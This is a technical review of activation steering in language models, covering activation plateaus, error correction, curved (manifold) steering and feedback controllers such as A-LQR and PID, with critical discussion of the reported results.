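For example, suppose there are two directions, which G weights by 100 and 1, and both raise the concept equally, so q = (1, 1). To raise the score by 1, a push along q is (0.5, 0.5) and causes a disturbance of 12.6. The best push is about (0.01, 0.99) and causes a disturbance of 0.5, because nearly all of its effect comes from the second direction, which disturbs little else.

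This kind of imbalance is extreme in real models. In GPT-2 Small, the eigenvalues of G fall by a factor of more than a million within the first few hundred directions.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs". They steered each text until the new form reached a set share of the probability, between 30% and 90%, then measured how much the probabilities of unrelated tokens had changed. Matching the methods on effect avoids comparing a strong push with a weak one. The table shows the median change for other methods divided by the median change for FishBack. The figures for the two larger models cover only early and middle layers.

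| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Range over five steering methods | 1.42–6.52 | 2.20–3.50 | 1.77–3.61 |
| Same procedure without G | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

FishBack takes 30 small steps and updates its direction along the way, while the other steering methods push along one fixed direction. The last row is the fairest comparison because it keeps the steps and removes only the correction for disturbance. FishBack still does better in that comparison, but only moderately. At the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, the gain mostly disappeared, and only 3 of 36 comparisons against all methods were statistically significant.

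The ratios cover only cases where both methods reached the target. On Qwen, FishBack reached 68% to 75% of its targets and the version without G only 23% to 36%, so the figure of 2.45 describes a minority of cases. Verb forms are also unusually easy to test, because the next token alone shows whether the change succeeded. The results may not hold for traits such as honesty.

Wang and colleagues also derived a radius within which their quadratic formula for the disturbance is accurate, then tried much larger pushes in a small synthetic model where they could compute the best direction exactly. The median push was 82 to 1,183 times the radius, depending on the size of the model, but the median cosine similarity between their direction and the best one was still at least 0.997. A local approximation can evidently keep giving good directions well beyond the radius within which its estimates of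 size are guaranteed to be accurate, as the gradient attacks on image classifiers also suggest. However, the factor of 1,183 exaggerates how far the approximation was stretched. The radius is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of G in the subspace considered, so a single insensitive direction makes it tiny, even if the approximation is still accurate for the pushes people would use in practice.

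## Large perturbations: plateaus, sharp boundaries and curved sets of activations

Pushing an activation a long way in a straight line can fail for two reasons. The rest of the network may respond nonlinearly, so the effect of the whole push isn't a multiple of the effect of its first part. The push may also take the activation outside the set the model produces on ordinary text, where nothing in training encouraged sensible behaviour. Either can happen without the other. A linear network would respond in proportion to a push of any length, even if the resulting activation was unnatural, and a path made up entirely of natural activations could still cross a point where the output changes abruptly.

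### Blending two activations

Experimenters study the response to large changes by blending the activations of two prompts that differ only in the last token, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very". Let A and B be the two activations at the last token after an early layer. Experimenters replace A with A + α(B − A), run the remaining layers, and measure how far the final residual stream has moved from its value at α = 0. In trained models, this distance often stays almost flat near α = 0 and near α = 1 and jumps in between, whereas it would grow in proportion to α if the remaining layers responded linearly. The flat zones are activation plateaus, which Janiak and colleagues call stable regions.

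Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated a single activation in the smallest GPT-2 model in random directions without changing its length. The model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. When they started instead from a synthetic activation, drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones, the predictions began to change immediately. They measured the change in both cases by KL divergence, which starts out flat around any activation, so the evidence for a plateau is the difference between the two cases rather than the flat start alone.

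They also reported that the plateau was shorter toward another real activation than in a random direction, as if the model were more sensitive to directions that carry meaning. Heimersheim has since added a note that he is less confident in this result. His later study with Lee suggested that the choice of random directions might explain much of the difference. In the note, he doesn't withdraw the finding that plateaus exist.

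In OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, Janiak and colleagues blended the activations from 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token book passages. The jump in the output was steeper in larger models and grew steeper during training. With random weights, the curves were nearly straight, so the sharp boundaries come from training.

Some pairs of prompts show no plateau. In Qwen2-0.5B, "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust" gave a nearly straight line. Janiak and colleagues think such prompts lie in the same stable region. Their plots divide each distance by the total for that pair, so a straight line can represent a very small change. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because they make more precise predictions even for similar prompts.

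The evidence that stable regions are much larger than linear regions is indirect. A path between two dissimilar prompts usually crosses one boundary between stable regions, while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer change sign. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but name Gemma as an exception. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, report plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, so the exception may depend on the model version or the method.

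### How layers build a plateau

In 2025, measurements after each layer of GPT-2 Large showed that every layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them. Blending activations at a later layer gave a gentler curve because fewer layers remained to produce this effect. Over the same number of layers, early layers sharpened the boundary more than late ones.

To separate the effects of the attention and MLP blocks, the experimenters fixed the outputs of one kind at their average over the whole blend, so that only the other kind could respond. Fixing the attention outputs hardly changed the curves, while fixing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus.

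The model had almost the same plateaus after further training removed LayerNorm, GPT-2's normalization step. Plateaus can therefore exist without normalization, but normalization may still contribute to them in models that have it.

At the boundary, the Jacobians of the MLP blocks were larger than elsewhere on the path, and more neurons changed sign. By the chain rule, moderately large Jacobians multiply into a very large one. For example, suppose each layer turns a blend of t into a blend of

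3t² − 2t³

This function leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged, and its slope is never more than 1.5, but four such layers are enough to produce two plateaus with a boundary between them. A blend of 0.3 becomes 0.22 after one layer, 0.12 after two, 0.04 after three and 0.005 after four, while the slope at t = 0.5 grows to 1.5⁴, or about 5.1.

In the same example, a derivative taken on the plateau is close enough for small steps but almost useless for predicting the output beyond the boundary. At t = 0.3, the slope of the four layers together is 0.18. It predicts that a step to 0.31 will raise the output by 0.0018, and the true rise is 0.0022. For a step to t = 1, it predicts a rise of 0.13, but the true rise is 0.995. By contrast, the derivative on the boundary, at t = 0.5, predicts a rise of 2.5 over the second half of the path, which is five times the true rise.

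For the same reason, attribution patching can miss most of an effect if the two prompts' activations lie on different plateaus, especially when many layers follow the patch.

### The error-correction hypothesis

One explanation for plateaus starts from superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The feature directions then can't all be at right angles, so each active feature adds a little noise to the others. Hänni and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a network computing with such features has to suppress this noise while letting real signals through. On this hypothesis, a plateau is the range of changes that the network suppresses as noise.

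Suppose that changing a feature by less than 0.3 has no effect on a network's output. A push of length 1 along one feature then affects the output, but the same push spread equally over 100 features at right angles to each other does not, because it changes each feature by only 0.1. A push spread equally over two features has to be 0.42 long to affect the output, which is 41% longer than the 0.3 needed along one.

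Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested for this difference between single directions and mixtures. They perturbed activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and recorded how far they had to push before the second-to-last layer changed by a set amount. Let x and y be the parts of this push along two directions, and let x₁ and y₁ be the pushes needed along each direction alone. They fitted the exponent p in

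(x/x₁)ᵖ + (y/y₁)ᵖ = 1

If p = 2, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push of the same size as either one alone. The strict threshold in the example corresponds to an infinite p.

| Directions | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between contrasting prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
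| Differences between randomly paired prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Main directions of variation | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild activations from a small number of active directions. For contrasting prompts, the exponent also exceeded 2 in five other models. The randomly paired prompts are the strictest control because their differences have the statistics of real activations but no common concept. This control guards against the kind of baseline problem that weakened the 2024 result.

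The difference is real but small. With p = 2.42, an equal mixture needs a push about 6% longer than a single direction does, whereas a strict threshold would require one 41% longer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reply that their directions only approximate the model's true features, which would lower p towards 2. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

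They also discuss whether plateaus might instead reflect a general robustness that models learn, or a mechanism that returns activations to the set the model normally produces, without treating features separately. In preliminary experiments, a search for directions with a high p found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. The measurements therefore fit the error-correction hypothesis but don't establish it. They better support the narrower claim that some meaningful directions have a special status in the model's response.

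### Natural and synthetic activations

If layers correct errors, an unnatural activation should become more natural as it passes through them. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, using Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Like Heimersheim and Mendel, they drew synthetic activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as natural ones.

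Layers usually made natural activations moderately longer, but at many depths they made synthetic ones shorter. At the depth where this difference was clearest, a natural activation grew more than a synthetic one in 96.5% to 99.7% of random pairings, depending on the model. After more layers, the synthetic activations grew nearly as fast as natural ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction. The evidence is indirect, because an activation can grow at a normal rate without carrying the information a natural one would.

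They also examined paths between pairs of activations. When both activations were natural, the layers stretched the middle of the path and compressed its ends, as they do between plateaus. Paths between two synthetic activations generally had no such barrier. So an activation can have an ordinary length and come from a distribution with the mean and covariance of natural activations, yet still be unlike anything the model produces. The same could be true of a steered activation.

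### Steering along a curve

The circle of weekdays is the standard example of a concept whose activations don't lie along a line. If the circle has radius 1 and the days are evenly spaced, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, far from every day. The midpoint between Monday and Tuesday is 0.90 from the centre, so a straight line stays close to the circle over short distances.

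Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations at layer 28 of 32 over questions with the same answer. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. Such a curve, or its equivalent in more dimensions, is called a manifold, and moving an activation along it is called manifold steering. For each pair of days, they replaced the model's activation with points along the curve between the two days' averages, and then with points along the straight line between them.

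The most likely answer moved through the days of the week in order along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line. Goodfire, the company behind this work, adds in *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* that some of the tokens predicted along the straight line weren't days.

To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the probabilities the model gives without any intervention. They then averaged the distance between this curve and the outputs along each path:

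| Task | Straight line | Curve through activations |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

They also searched for activations that would make the output follow its natural curve. The paths they found resembled the curve through the activations more than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for days and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages.

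These results concern the points between the two ends of the paths. Both paths finish at the same activation, so the curved one has no advantage for someone who only wants the model to answer "Thursday". The measure also scores a path higher for passing through the days in between. Passing through intermediate values is clearly desirable for ages, where someone might want to move an answer from 36 to 60 rather than all the way to 91. It is less clear that a change from Monday to Thursday should pass through Tuesday.

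### What lies between the days

A curve through seven points also includes the points between them, which may not correspond to anything the model represents. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this by repeating the steering at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. The output stayed nearly constant around each day and changed quickly between days, as it does when a blend crosses from one plateau to the next. At layer 28, where few layers remain to sharpen the boundaries, the change was smoother, in line with what Wurgaft and colleagues had found.

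The Jacobian from layer 2 to layer 28 was smallest near the seven days and larger between them. The zones of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel. Part of the pattern comes from the output tokens, since the names of the days are separate words. When Gupta and colleagues excluded those words from the output, the pattern weakened but didn't disappear.

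They then looked for inputs that would place an activation between two days. One candidate was the time of day, because late on Monday is closer to Tuesday. But 99.8% of the variation due to clock time lay outside the plane of the circle. Moving an activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance outside the plane, along directions for "late" and "early", changed the predicted hour by 1.1 and 1.8 hours respectively.

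Uncertainty was another candidate. Sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved the activation along one day's radius towards the centre of the circle, not around the circle towards the other day.

In ordinary web text, activations for the same day of the week at first looked widely scattered. Gupta and colleagues replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations, which removes whatever the preceding words add to all of them. The resulting activations formed seven clusters with few points between them. The curve therefore also passes through unnatural activations, but between neighbouring days it never gets as far from the natural ones as a straight line across the circle does.

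Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not reliably indicate natural activations. The days of the week also take only seven distinct values, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

A curved set can also be described piece by piece. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) models activations in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B as a collection of clusters, each with its own few directions of variation. It calls the clusters "locally linear regions", referring to where activations lie rather than how later layers respond to them.

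### Curves from a kernel

Most concepts that people want to steer, such as honesty or rudeness, lack an obvious order like that of the days of the week. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that finds a curve without needing such an order. It uses kernel principal component analysis, which represents each activation by new coordinates that include products of the old ones. A straight line in the new coordinates generally corresponds to a curve in the original space.

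The method averages the examples with the wanted behaviour and those without it in the new coordinates, and uses the difference between the two averages as its direction. To steer, it converts the current activation to these coordinates, moves it along this direction, and converts it back approximately. The new coordinates don't capture all of the activation, so the method saves the missing part beforehand and adds it back at the end. Because the method moves activations in the new coordinates, the same setting can push each original activation by a different amount and in a different direction.

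Raval and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, with two groups of points on a sphere whose curvature they could vary. At high curvature, the steered points strayed about a third as far from the surface as they did with straight steering. At low curvature, there was little difference. This confirms that the method works as intended, but the pattern is expected from geometry, because a straight push leaves a small sphere sooner than a large one. The test can't show whether real activations are curved enough for the method to make a difference.

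Their evidence for curvature in language models is hard to interpret. They trained autoencoders to compress activations, then compared the distance between pairs of compressed points along the surface the autoencoder had learned with the straight-line distance in the compressed coordinates. They treat ratios far from 1 as evidence against a flat geometry. But an autoencoder that doubled every length during decompression would give a ratio of 2 even if the space were flat.

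The steering results on Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini are mixed. On multiple-choice questions about four behaviours, such as seeking power or wealth, the curved method had the larger effect in seven of eight comparisons. In Llama, it raised the probability of the power-seeking answer by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering. The largest gap was in Phi, where it raised the probability of accepting correction by 93 points, compared with 2. In Phi, straight steering changed none of the four behaviours by more than 3 points, yet it raised scores for traits such as humour by 61 to 90 points out of 100. Its small effect on the multiple-choice questions might therefore come from a poorly chosen vector or strength rather than from curvature.

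### When a straight push is enough

Straight steering did well on free text in the same study. A judge model rated how humorous, rude, excited or sad the steered responses were, and straight steering won four of the eight comparisons across the two models and tied one. In Llama, it raised the rudeness score by 86 points, against 26 for the curved method. In Phi, the curved method raised it more, by 100 points against 61. The better path evidently depends on the model as well as the concept.

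A more general argument also supports straight pushes. Finlayson and colleagues describe the compressed zones around natural activations as basins. If activations lie in separate basins, a push has to end in the right one, but its route there doesn't matter, because adding a vector changes the activation in a single jump and the network never processes the points along the way. Later layers may then correct some of the remaining error.

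Finlayson and colleagues tested part of this idea by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, using the difference between the average activations for the two languages as the steering vector. They kept the vector's direction the same for every token and compared ways of choosing its length. One of these, the adaptive method, measures how strongly the next few layers stretch the activation space along the steering direction, and places the activation where the stretching is weakest, at the bottom of the neighbouring basin. The table shows the model's most likely next tokens on 10,000 samples from a kind of text not used for tuning. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, don't belong to one language.

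| Length of the push | Chinese | Not Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Full difference between averages | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| One tuned length for all tokens | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive, one length per token | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best length for each token, found by trial | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Most of the improvement came from tuning a single length for all tokens. Fitting the length to each token reduced failures by a further 1.6 percentage points, or 19% of those remaining. This modest gain supports the view that steering fails partly because it overshoots or undershoots a basin. The test covers one pair of languages and only the next token, which makes success unusually easy to define. Still, a single direction with a well-chosen length was enough to change the language in most cases, without a curved path.

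## Feedback control built on linear models of the layers

A steering vector added at a fixed strength pushes every activation by the same amount, whether or not it needs changing. This is open-loop control because the push is planned in advance, as with a heater that runs for an hour every morning. Feedback, or closed-loop, control measures the activation at each layer and sets the push accordingly, the way a thermostat adjusts a heater to the room's temperature.

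### Layers as time steps

Control theory describes a system by its state, which changes from one time step to the next, and by the inputs that influence it. Skifstad and colleagues describe a language model in these terms. Each layer is a time step, the state is the last token's activation z, and the input is a vector u added after the layer:

zₖ₊₁ = φₖ(zₖ) + uₖ

Here φₖ is layer k, including its residual connection. The controller runs through all the layers again for each new token.

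A-LQR starts with an ordinary steering vector for each layer. This vector is the difference between the average activations for wanted and contrasting prompts. For toxicity, the wanted prompts have toxicity scores of at most 0.1 and the contrasting ones at least 0.8. The vector has length μ and unit direction v, and the dot product vᵀz measures how strongly the feature is present in the activation z.

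The target strength at each layer is λμ, where the experimenter chooses one λ for the whole model. Scaling by μ adjusts the target for layers with larger activations. Setting λ = 1 matches the average strength in the wanted prompts only if the average in the contrasting prompts is zero, because μ is the difference between the two averages.

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard tool from the 1960s, turns the layers' Jacobians into a controller. A-LQR uses one fixed Jacobian A per layer, taken at the average activation for the wanted prompts. The regulator minimizes the sum of two costs. One is the squared distance from the target at each layer, weighted by a matrix Q, and the other is the squared size of each push, weighted by a matrix R. If the system is linear, the best push is always a fixed matrix K times the current deviation, with the sign reversed. An engineer can therefore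 compute K for each layer in advance. During generation, A-LQR adds

u = (target − vᵀz) K v

### A case with two layers

Suppose the activation is a single number, d is its deviation from the target, and each of two layers multiplies d by 1.2 before the controller adds its push. The total penalty is the sum of all squared deviations and squared pushes.

The calculation works backward from layer 2, where the best push minimizes (1.2d + u)² + u². This gives u = −0.6d and a minimum value of 0.72d². A deviation d entering layer 2 therefore adds 1.72d² to the total being minimized, its own d² plus the later 0.72d². At layer 1, the best push minimizes 1.72(1.2d + u)² + u², which gives u = −0.76d. The gains are 0.76 at layer 1 and 0.6 at layer 2.

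If the activation starts 1 below the target, the results are:

| | Gap after layer 1 | Gap after layer 2 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1.20 | 1.44 | 3.51 |
| Close the gap at once | 0 | 0 | 1.44 |
| Regulator | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.91 |

The total excludes the starting gap, which is the same in each case. The regulator leaves a small gap because closing it would increase the total.

The size of each push depends on the Jacobian, which predicts what the layers will do without intervention. If each layer halved the gap instead of increasing it, the first push would be 0.26 rather than 0.76. With many dimensions, the same backward calculation uses matrices and is called the Riccati recursion.

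In a real model, the Jacobians also turn the push away from v and set its relative size at each layer. K and v are fixed, so A-LQR always pushes along the same vector Kv at a given layer, and only the strength of the push depends on the activation. If every Jacobian were the identity, and Q and R were multiples of the identity, Kv would point along v, as in ordinary steering. If pushes were not penalized, Kv would be Av, the layer's linear response to a push along v.

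### What the error bound covers

Skifstad and colleagues bound how far a controlled activation can stray from the average trajectory, meaning the sequence of average activations around which they linearize. Let d be the deviation from this trajectory. With a push of −Kd at each layer, the deviation changes as

dₖ₊₁ = (Aₖ − Kₖ)dₖ + rₖ − εₖ

The remainder r is the error of the linear approximation, and ε is the gap between the average output and the layer's output for the average input. The key assumption is that near the trajectory

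‖rₖ‖ ≤ ½Lₖ‖dₖ‖²

for some constant Lₖ at each layer. Let Φ(k, j) be the product of the matrices A − K from layer j to layer k − 1. Then

‖dₖ‖ ≤ ‖Φ(k, 1)‖‖d₁‖ + Σᵢ ‖Φ(k, i+1)‖ (‖εᵢ‖ + ½Lᵢ‖dᵢ‖²)

where i runs from 1 to k − 1. The first term is what is left of the initial deviation, and the sum is the accumulated error of the layers.

In the two-layer example, A − K is 0.44 at layer 1 and 0.6 at layer 2. If L = 0.2 and ε = 0, the gap after layer 1 is at most 0.44 + 0.1 = 0.54. After layer 2 it is at most 0.6 × 0.54 + 0.1 × 0.54², or about 0.35, compared with 0.26 for a perfectly linear system.

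The theorem holds for any L that satisfies the assumption, but nobody can read such an L directly off a real model. For each layer, Skifstad and colleagues set L to the largest value of 2‖r‖/‖d‖² in their sampled runs. In practice, then, the bound isn't a worst-case guarantee, because the curvature could be stronger on a prompt outside the sample, for instance at a sharp boundary between two activation plateaus, and the error could then exceed the bound.

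The theorem also describes a different controller from A-LQR, the one used for steering. In the theorem, the push responds to the whole deviation d, while in A-LQR it responds only to the part along v. Even if the average trajectory has exactly the target strength, this changes the matrix A − K to A − Kvvᵀ, so deviations at right angles to v get no correction. The runs that stayed within the bound used the theorem's kind of controller, so they don't show that the bound holds for A-LQR.

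### Results and their costs

The main test used 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, repeated five times, with a classifier to detect toxic continuations. A separate model, Mistral 7B, measured perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict and often rises when steering damages fluency.

| Model | Toxic, unsteered | Toxic, A-LQR | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
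| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.18% | 8.95 | 12.26 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.12% | 6.74 | 8.35 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40% | 0.12% | 8.96 | 22.35 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 0.12% | 8.30 | 9.01 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64% | 1.12% | 7.65 | 7.89 |

These are large reductions, but perplexity rose by 37% in Gemma-2-2B and 24% in Llama-3-8B, and it more than doubled in Qwen-2.5-3B. Skifstad and colleagues describe the increases in perplexity as minimal, which doesn't fit these smaller models. In Gemma-2-2B, someone who cares about fluency might prefer an open-loop method called Mean-AcT, which lowered toxicity to 0.50% with a perplexity of 8.70, slightly below that of the unsteered model.

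A-LQR also made models more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. In Qwen-2.5-14B, A-LQR raised the score from 53.2 to 76.3, but accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 78.8% to 71.7%. ODESteer, another steering method, achieved most of that gain, reaching 71.6, and MMLU accuracy fell only to 78.1%. In Llama-3-8B, A-LQR raised the score from 46.2 to 63.6 without lowering MMLU accuracy.

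The direction for truthfulness came from true and false answers in the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, so some of the improvement may be specific to that benchmark.

A-LQR can also steer towards two concepts at once. When Skifstad and colleagues steered stories towards both football and church, raising λ from 0.5 to 2.5 increased the share about football from 14% to 90% and the share about church from 2% to 62%. Most of the rise for football came between 0.5 and 1, so λ controls how much of a concept appears, but the amount is not proportional to λ. Feedback corrects the strength along v, but whether the text changes as intended still depends on how well v tracks the concept.

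Feedback control slowed generation in Llama-3-8B from 47 to 34 tokens per second, while adding a fixed vector caused no slowdown. Storing the matrices K for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters took 2.0 GB, on top of 9.6 GB for the model. Much of this storage seems avoidable, because for a single concept the formula needs only the vector Kv at each layer, and these vectors take about half a megabyte for the whole model.

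### A controller without Jacobians

A good result from A-LQR is weaker evidence that the linear model is accurate than it may seem, because feedback corrects the model's mistakes. In the two-layer example, if an engineer wrongly assumes that each layer leaves the gap unchanged, the gains are 0.6 and 0.5. The total cost is then 0.99, only 8% more than with the correct model and far below the 3.51 without control. Control can therefore work well even when the linear model contains no information about the layers.

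PID control, the most common control method in engineering, doesn't use a model of the system. Its correction is a weighted sum of the current gap from the target (the proportional term), the total of past gaps (the integral term) and the latest change in the gap (the derivative term). Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) applied it to activation steering in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*. They interpret popular steering methods as controllers with only a proportional term, which can leave a lasting gap when something keeps adding to it. For example, if every layer adds 1 to the gap and the controller removes half of the gap that enters the layer, the gap settles at 2, where the two effects balance. An integral term increases the correction for as long as the gap persists, and the derivative term limits the resulting overshoot.

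Nguyen and colleagues checked this on a randomly initialized model with 150 layers and on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Proportional steering left part of the initial gap. Adding the integral term removed the rest after a large overshoot, and adding the derivative term reduced the overshoot. However, Nguyen and colleagues compute the gap from averages over example prompts before generation starts, so the pushes don't respond to the activation on a new prompt. Skifstad and colleagues therefore call the method effectively open-loop.

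For a closer comparison, Skifstad and colleagues built S-PID, a PID controller that uses the same directions and targets as A-LQR and takes the same measurements during generation. In Qwen-2.5-32B, S-PID lowered toxicity from 3.72% to 0.28% and A-LQR lowered it to 0.22%, with nearly equal perplexity. The spread across repetitions was 0.15 and 0.12 percentage points, so this difference could be due to chance. In Llama-3-8B, A-LQR did clearly better, with toxicity at 0.12% compared with 0.66% for S-PID. S-PID also failed in two small models, where perplexity rose to 192 and 376.

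These results use one setting per method. Skifstad and colleagues also compared the controllers at equal λ, over a range of values, on highly toxic prompts. S-PID removed more toxicity at low λ, but its text usually became incoherent at λ = 2, while A-LQR could be used up to λ = 2.5. They conclude that A-LQR's advantage appears at extreme targets. But the two controllers can push with very different strength at the same λ, so it is fairer to compare settings that give similar results. The table compares A-LQR at λ = 2.5 with S-PID at 1 or 1.5. Variety is the share of word pairs in the text that are distinct, which falls when a model repeats itself.

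| Model | Toxic, S-PID | Variety, S-PID | Toxic, A-LQR | Variety, A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.4% | 0.58 | 1.0% | 0.56 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.0% | 0.63 | 1.5% | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0% | 0.40 | 0.8% | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.7% | 0.54 | 1.3% | 0.55 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 4.7% | 0.58 | 2.0% | 0.59 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.0% | 0.67 | 0.0% | 0.76 |

A-LQR does better in four models and S-PID in the two Gemma models. Variety is an imperfect measure, since nonsense can be varied too. In the main test, S-PID's output from Qwen-2.5-3B had a perplexity of 376 but was more varied than the unsteered text.

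The two controllers differ in more than the Jacobians. A-LQR's push is proportional to the current gap, which Nguyen and colleagues argue can leave some of the gap in place, while S-PID has an integral term to correct for this. This may be why S-PID removed more toxicity at low λ. To test how much the Jacobians help, one could replace each of them with the identity matrix in A-LQR and retune the costs. If that version did just as well, A-LQR's performance would be due to the feedback and the targets.

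### Planning pushes with a smaller linear model

Nettasinghe and Joseph test a linear model more directly, because they don't correct their pushes along the way. They plan pushes at several layers together, using their 32-dimensional linear surrogate for GPT-2 models, which predicts the effect of a small push at each layer.

Let hₖ be the predicted effect of a unit push at layer k. If the effects add up, pushes of size uₖ change the score by Σ hₖuₖ. The plan that achieves a change Δ with the least energy, defined as the sum of the squared pushes, is

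u = Δh / ‖h‖²

The control that uses the least energy pushes hardest at the layers where a push has the largest effect. For example, suppose a unit push raises the score by 3 at one layer and by 1 at another. The least-energy way to raise the score by 1 is to push by 0.3 at the first layer and 0.1 at the second, which takes an energy (the sum of the squared pushes) of 0.1. Equal pushes of 0.25 take 0.125, and pushing only at the less sensitive layer takes 1.

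They tested the plans in the full GPT-2-large on tasks such as toxicity and sentiment. For the same change in score, pushing equally at all layers often took two to five times as much energy as the planned schedule, and pushing only at the last layer often took at least ten times as much. No other schedule they tested used less energy than the planned one on any task, though some tied.

This is good evidence that the surrogate ranks the layers correctly. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effects, because Nettasinghe and Joseph tested each plan in the full model and adjusted its scale until it reached the desired change. The surrogate also isn't essential to the plan, since GPT-2-large has only 36 layers and an experimenter could measure each layer's effect directly and use the same formula.

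The score is the strength of the final activation along a concept direction. The planned changes were small, from 0.05 to 0.2, and a plan that moves this score efficiently may still have little effect on the text. Nettasinghe and Joseph call their surrogate "deliberately local" and advise validating every plan in the full model.

### Video generators and robots

Reduced models are necessary when activations are very large. *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (Hong, Chan and colleagues, 2026) extends A-LQR to text-to-video models. In one such model, the activation for a short clip has about 88 million numbers, so a single Jacobian would take more than 30 petabytes to store. The method therefore keeps only the directions that best separate pairs of contrasting prompts, and computes how each layer maps this small subspace to the next layer's.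 Hong and colleagues report fewer unsafe videos than with earlier methods, and the videos still matched their prompts.

Hong and colleagues check how much of the average difference between contrasting prompts lies in the subspace. This measures how well the subspace represents the feature, but not whether it captures how the layers change a push. Suppose one layer moves a push entirely out of the subspace and the next layer moves it back. The reduced model predicts that the push disappears at the first layer, when in fact its full effect remains after the second. The reduced dynamics therefore need a separate check, which they include.

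The same group applied the method to models that control robots by predicting both future video and actions (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, 2026, *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*). They wanted the robots to cope with a shifted camera, a different starting position of the gripper, or image noise. Before steering, they tested how well a flat boundary in three dimensions separated activations on normal inputs from those on disturbed inputs. The separation was clear in Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT, where steering worked, and almost absent in LingBot-VA, where steering had only a weak effect. Three models are weak evidence that this test predicts in general whether steering will work, and the test measures how activations encode a disturbance, not whether the layers respond linearly to steering.

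Feedback control of robots can also work without a linear model. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) regulates the activations of selected neurons with either a PID controller or a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The trained controller steered the robot while keeping task success above the unsteered baseline, but it needed separate training for each task. A-LQR avoids that training by computing its gains from the Jacobians.

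## Whether a working linear approximation explains the model

A controller can steer a model well with a poor linear description of its layers, so successful steering doesn't show that the description is right. People often infer how a network computes from the success of a linear method. That inference needs three premises: the approximation is accurate for the changes that matter, its accuracy comes from how the network computes, and the network also uses the directions that the approximation uses. The last two can be false even when the approximation is perfectly accurate.

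### The case that networks are nearly linear inside

In the LessWrong post *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, Millidge (2023) argued that networks are much easier to understand and control than researchers had feared. If each concept is a direction, an engineer who finds the direction can measure the concept, amplify it, remove it or mix it with others. One application would be a lie detector that reads a model's activations. Millidge calls the argument speculative. He bases it on about fifteen techniques that work, but these techniques support three different claims.

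Some of the techniques concern how a model represents concepts. Linear readouts recover many concepts from activations, and erasing a linear subspace often removes a concept. Others concern how the output responds to a change. In image generators, for example, moving along one direction adds sunglasses to a face. About a third concern weights. People average the weights of separately trained models, or add up the changes from several rounds of training, and the resulting model behaves roughly as they expect. The weight results don't support the claims that representations or responses are linear, because a network can be linear in its weights and strongly nonlinear in its activations.

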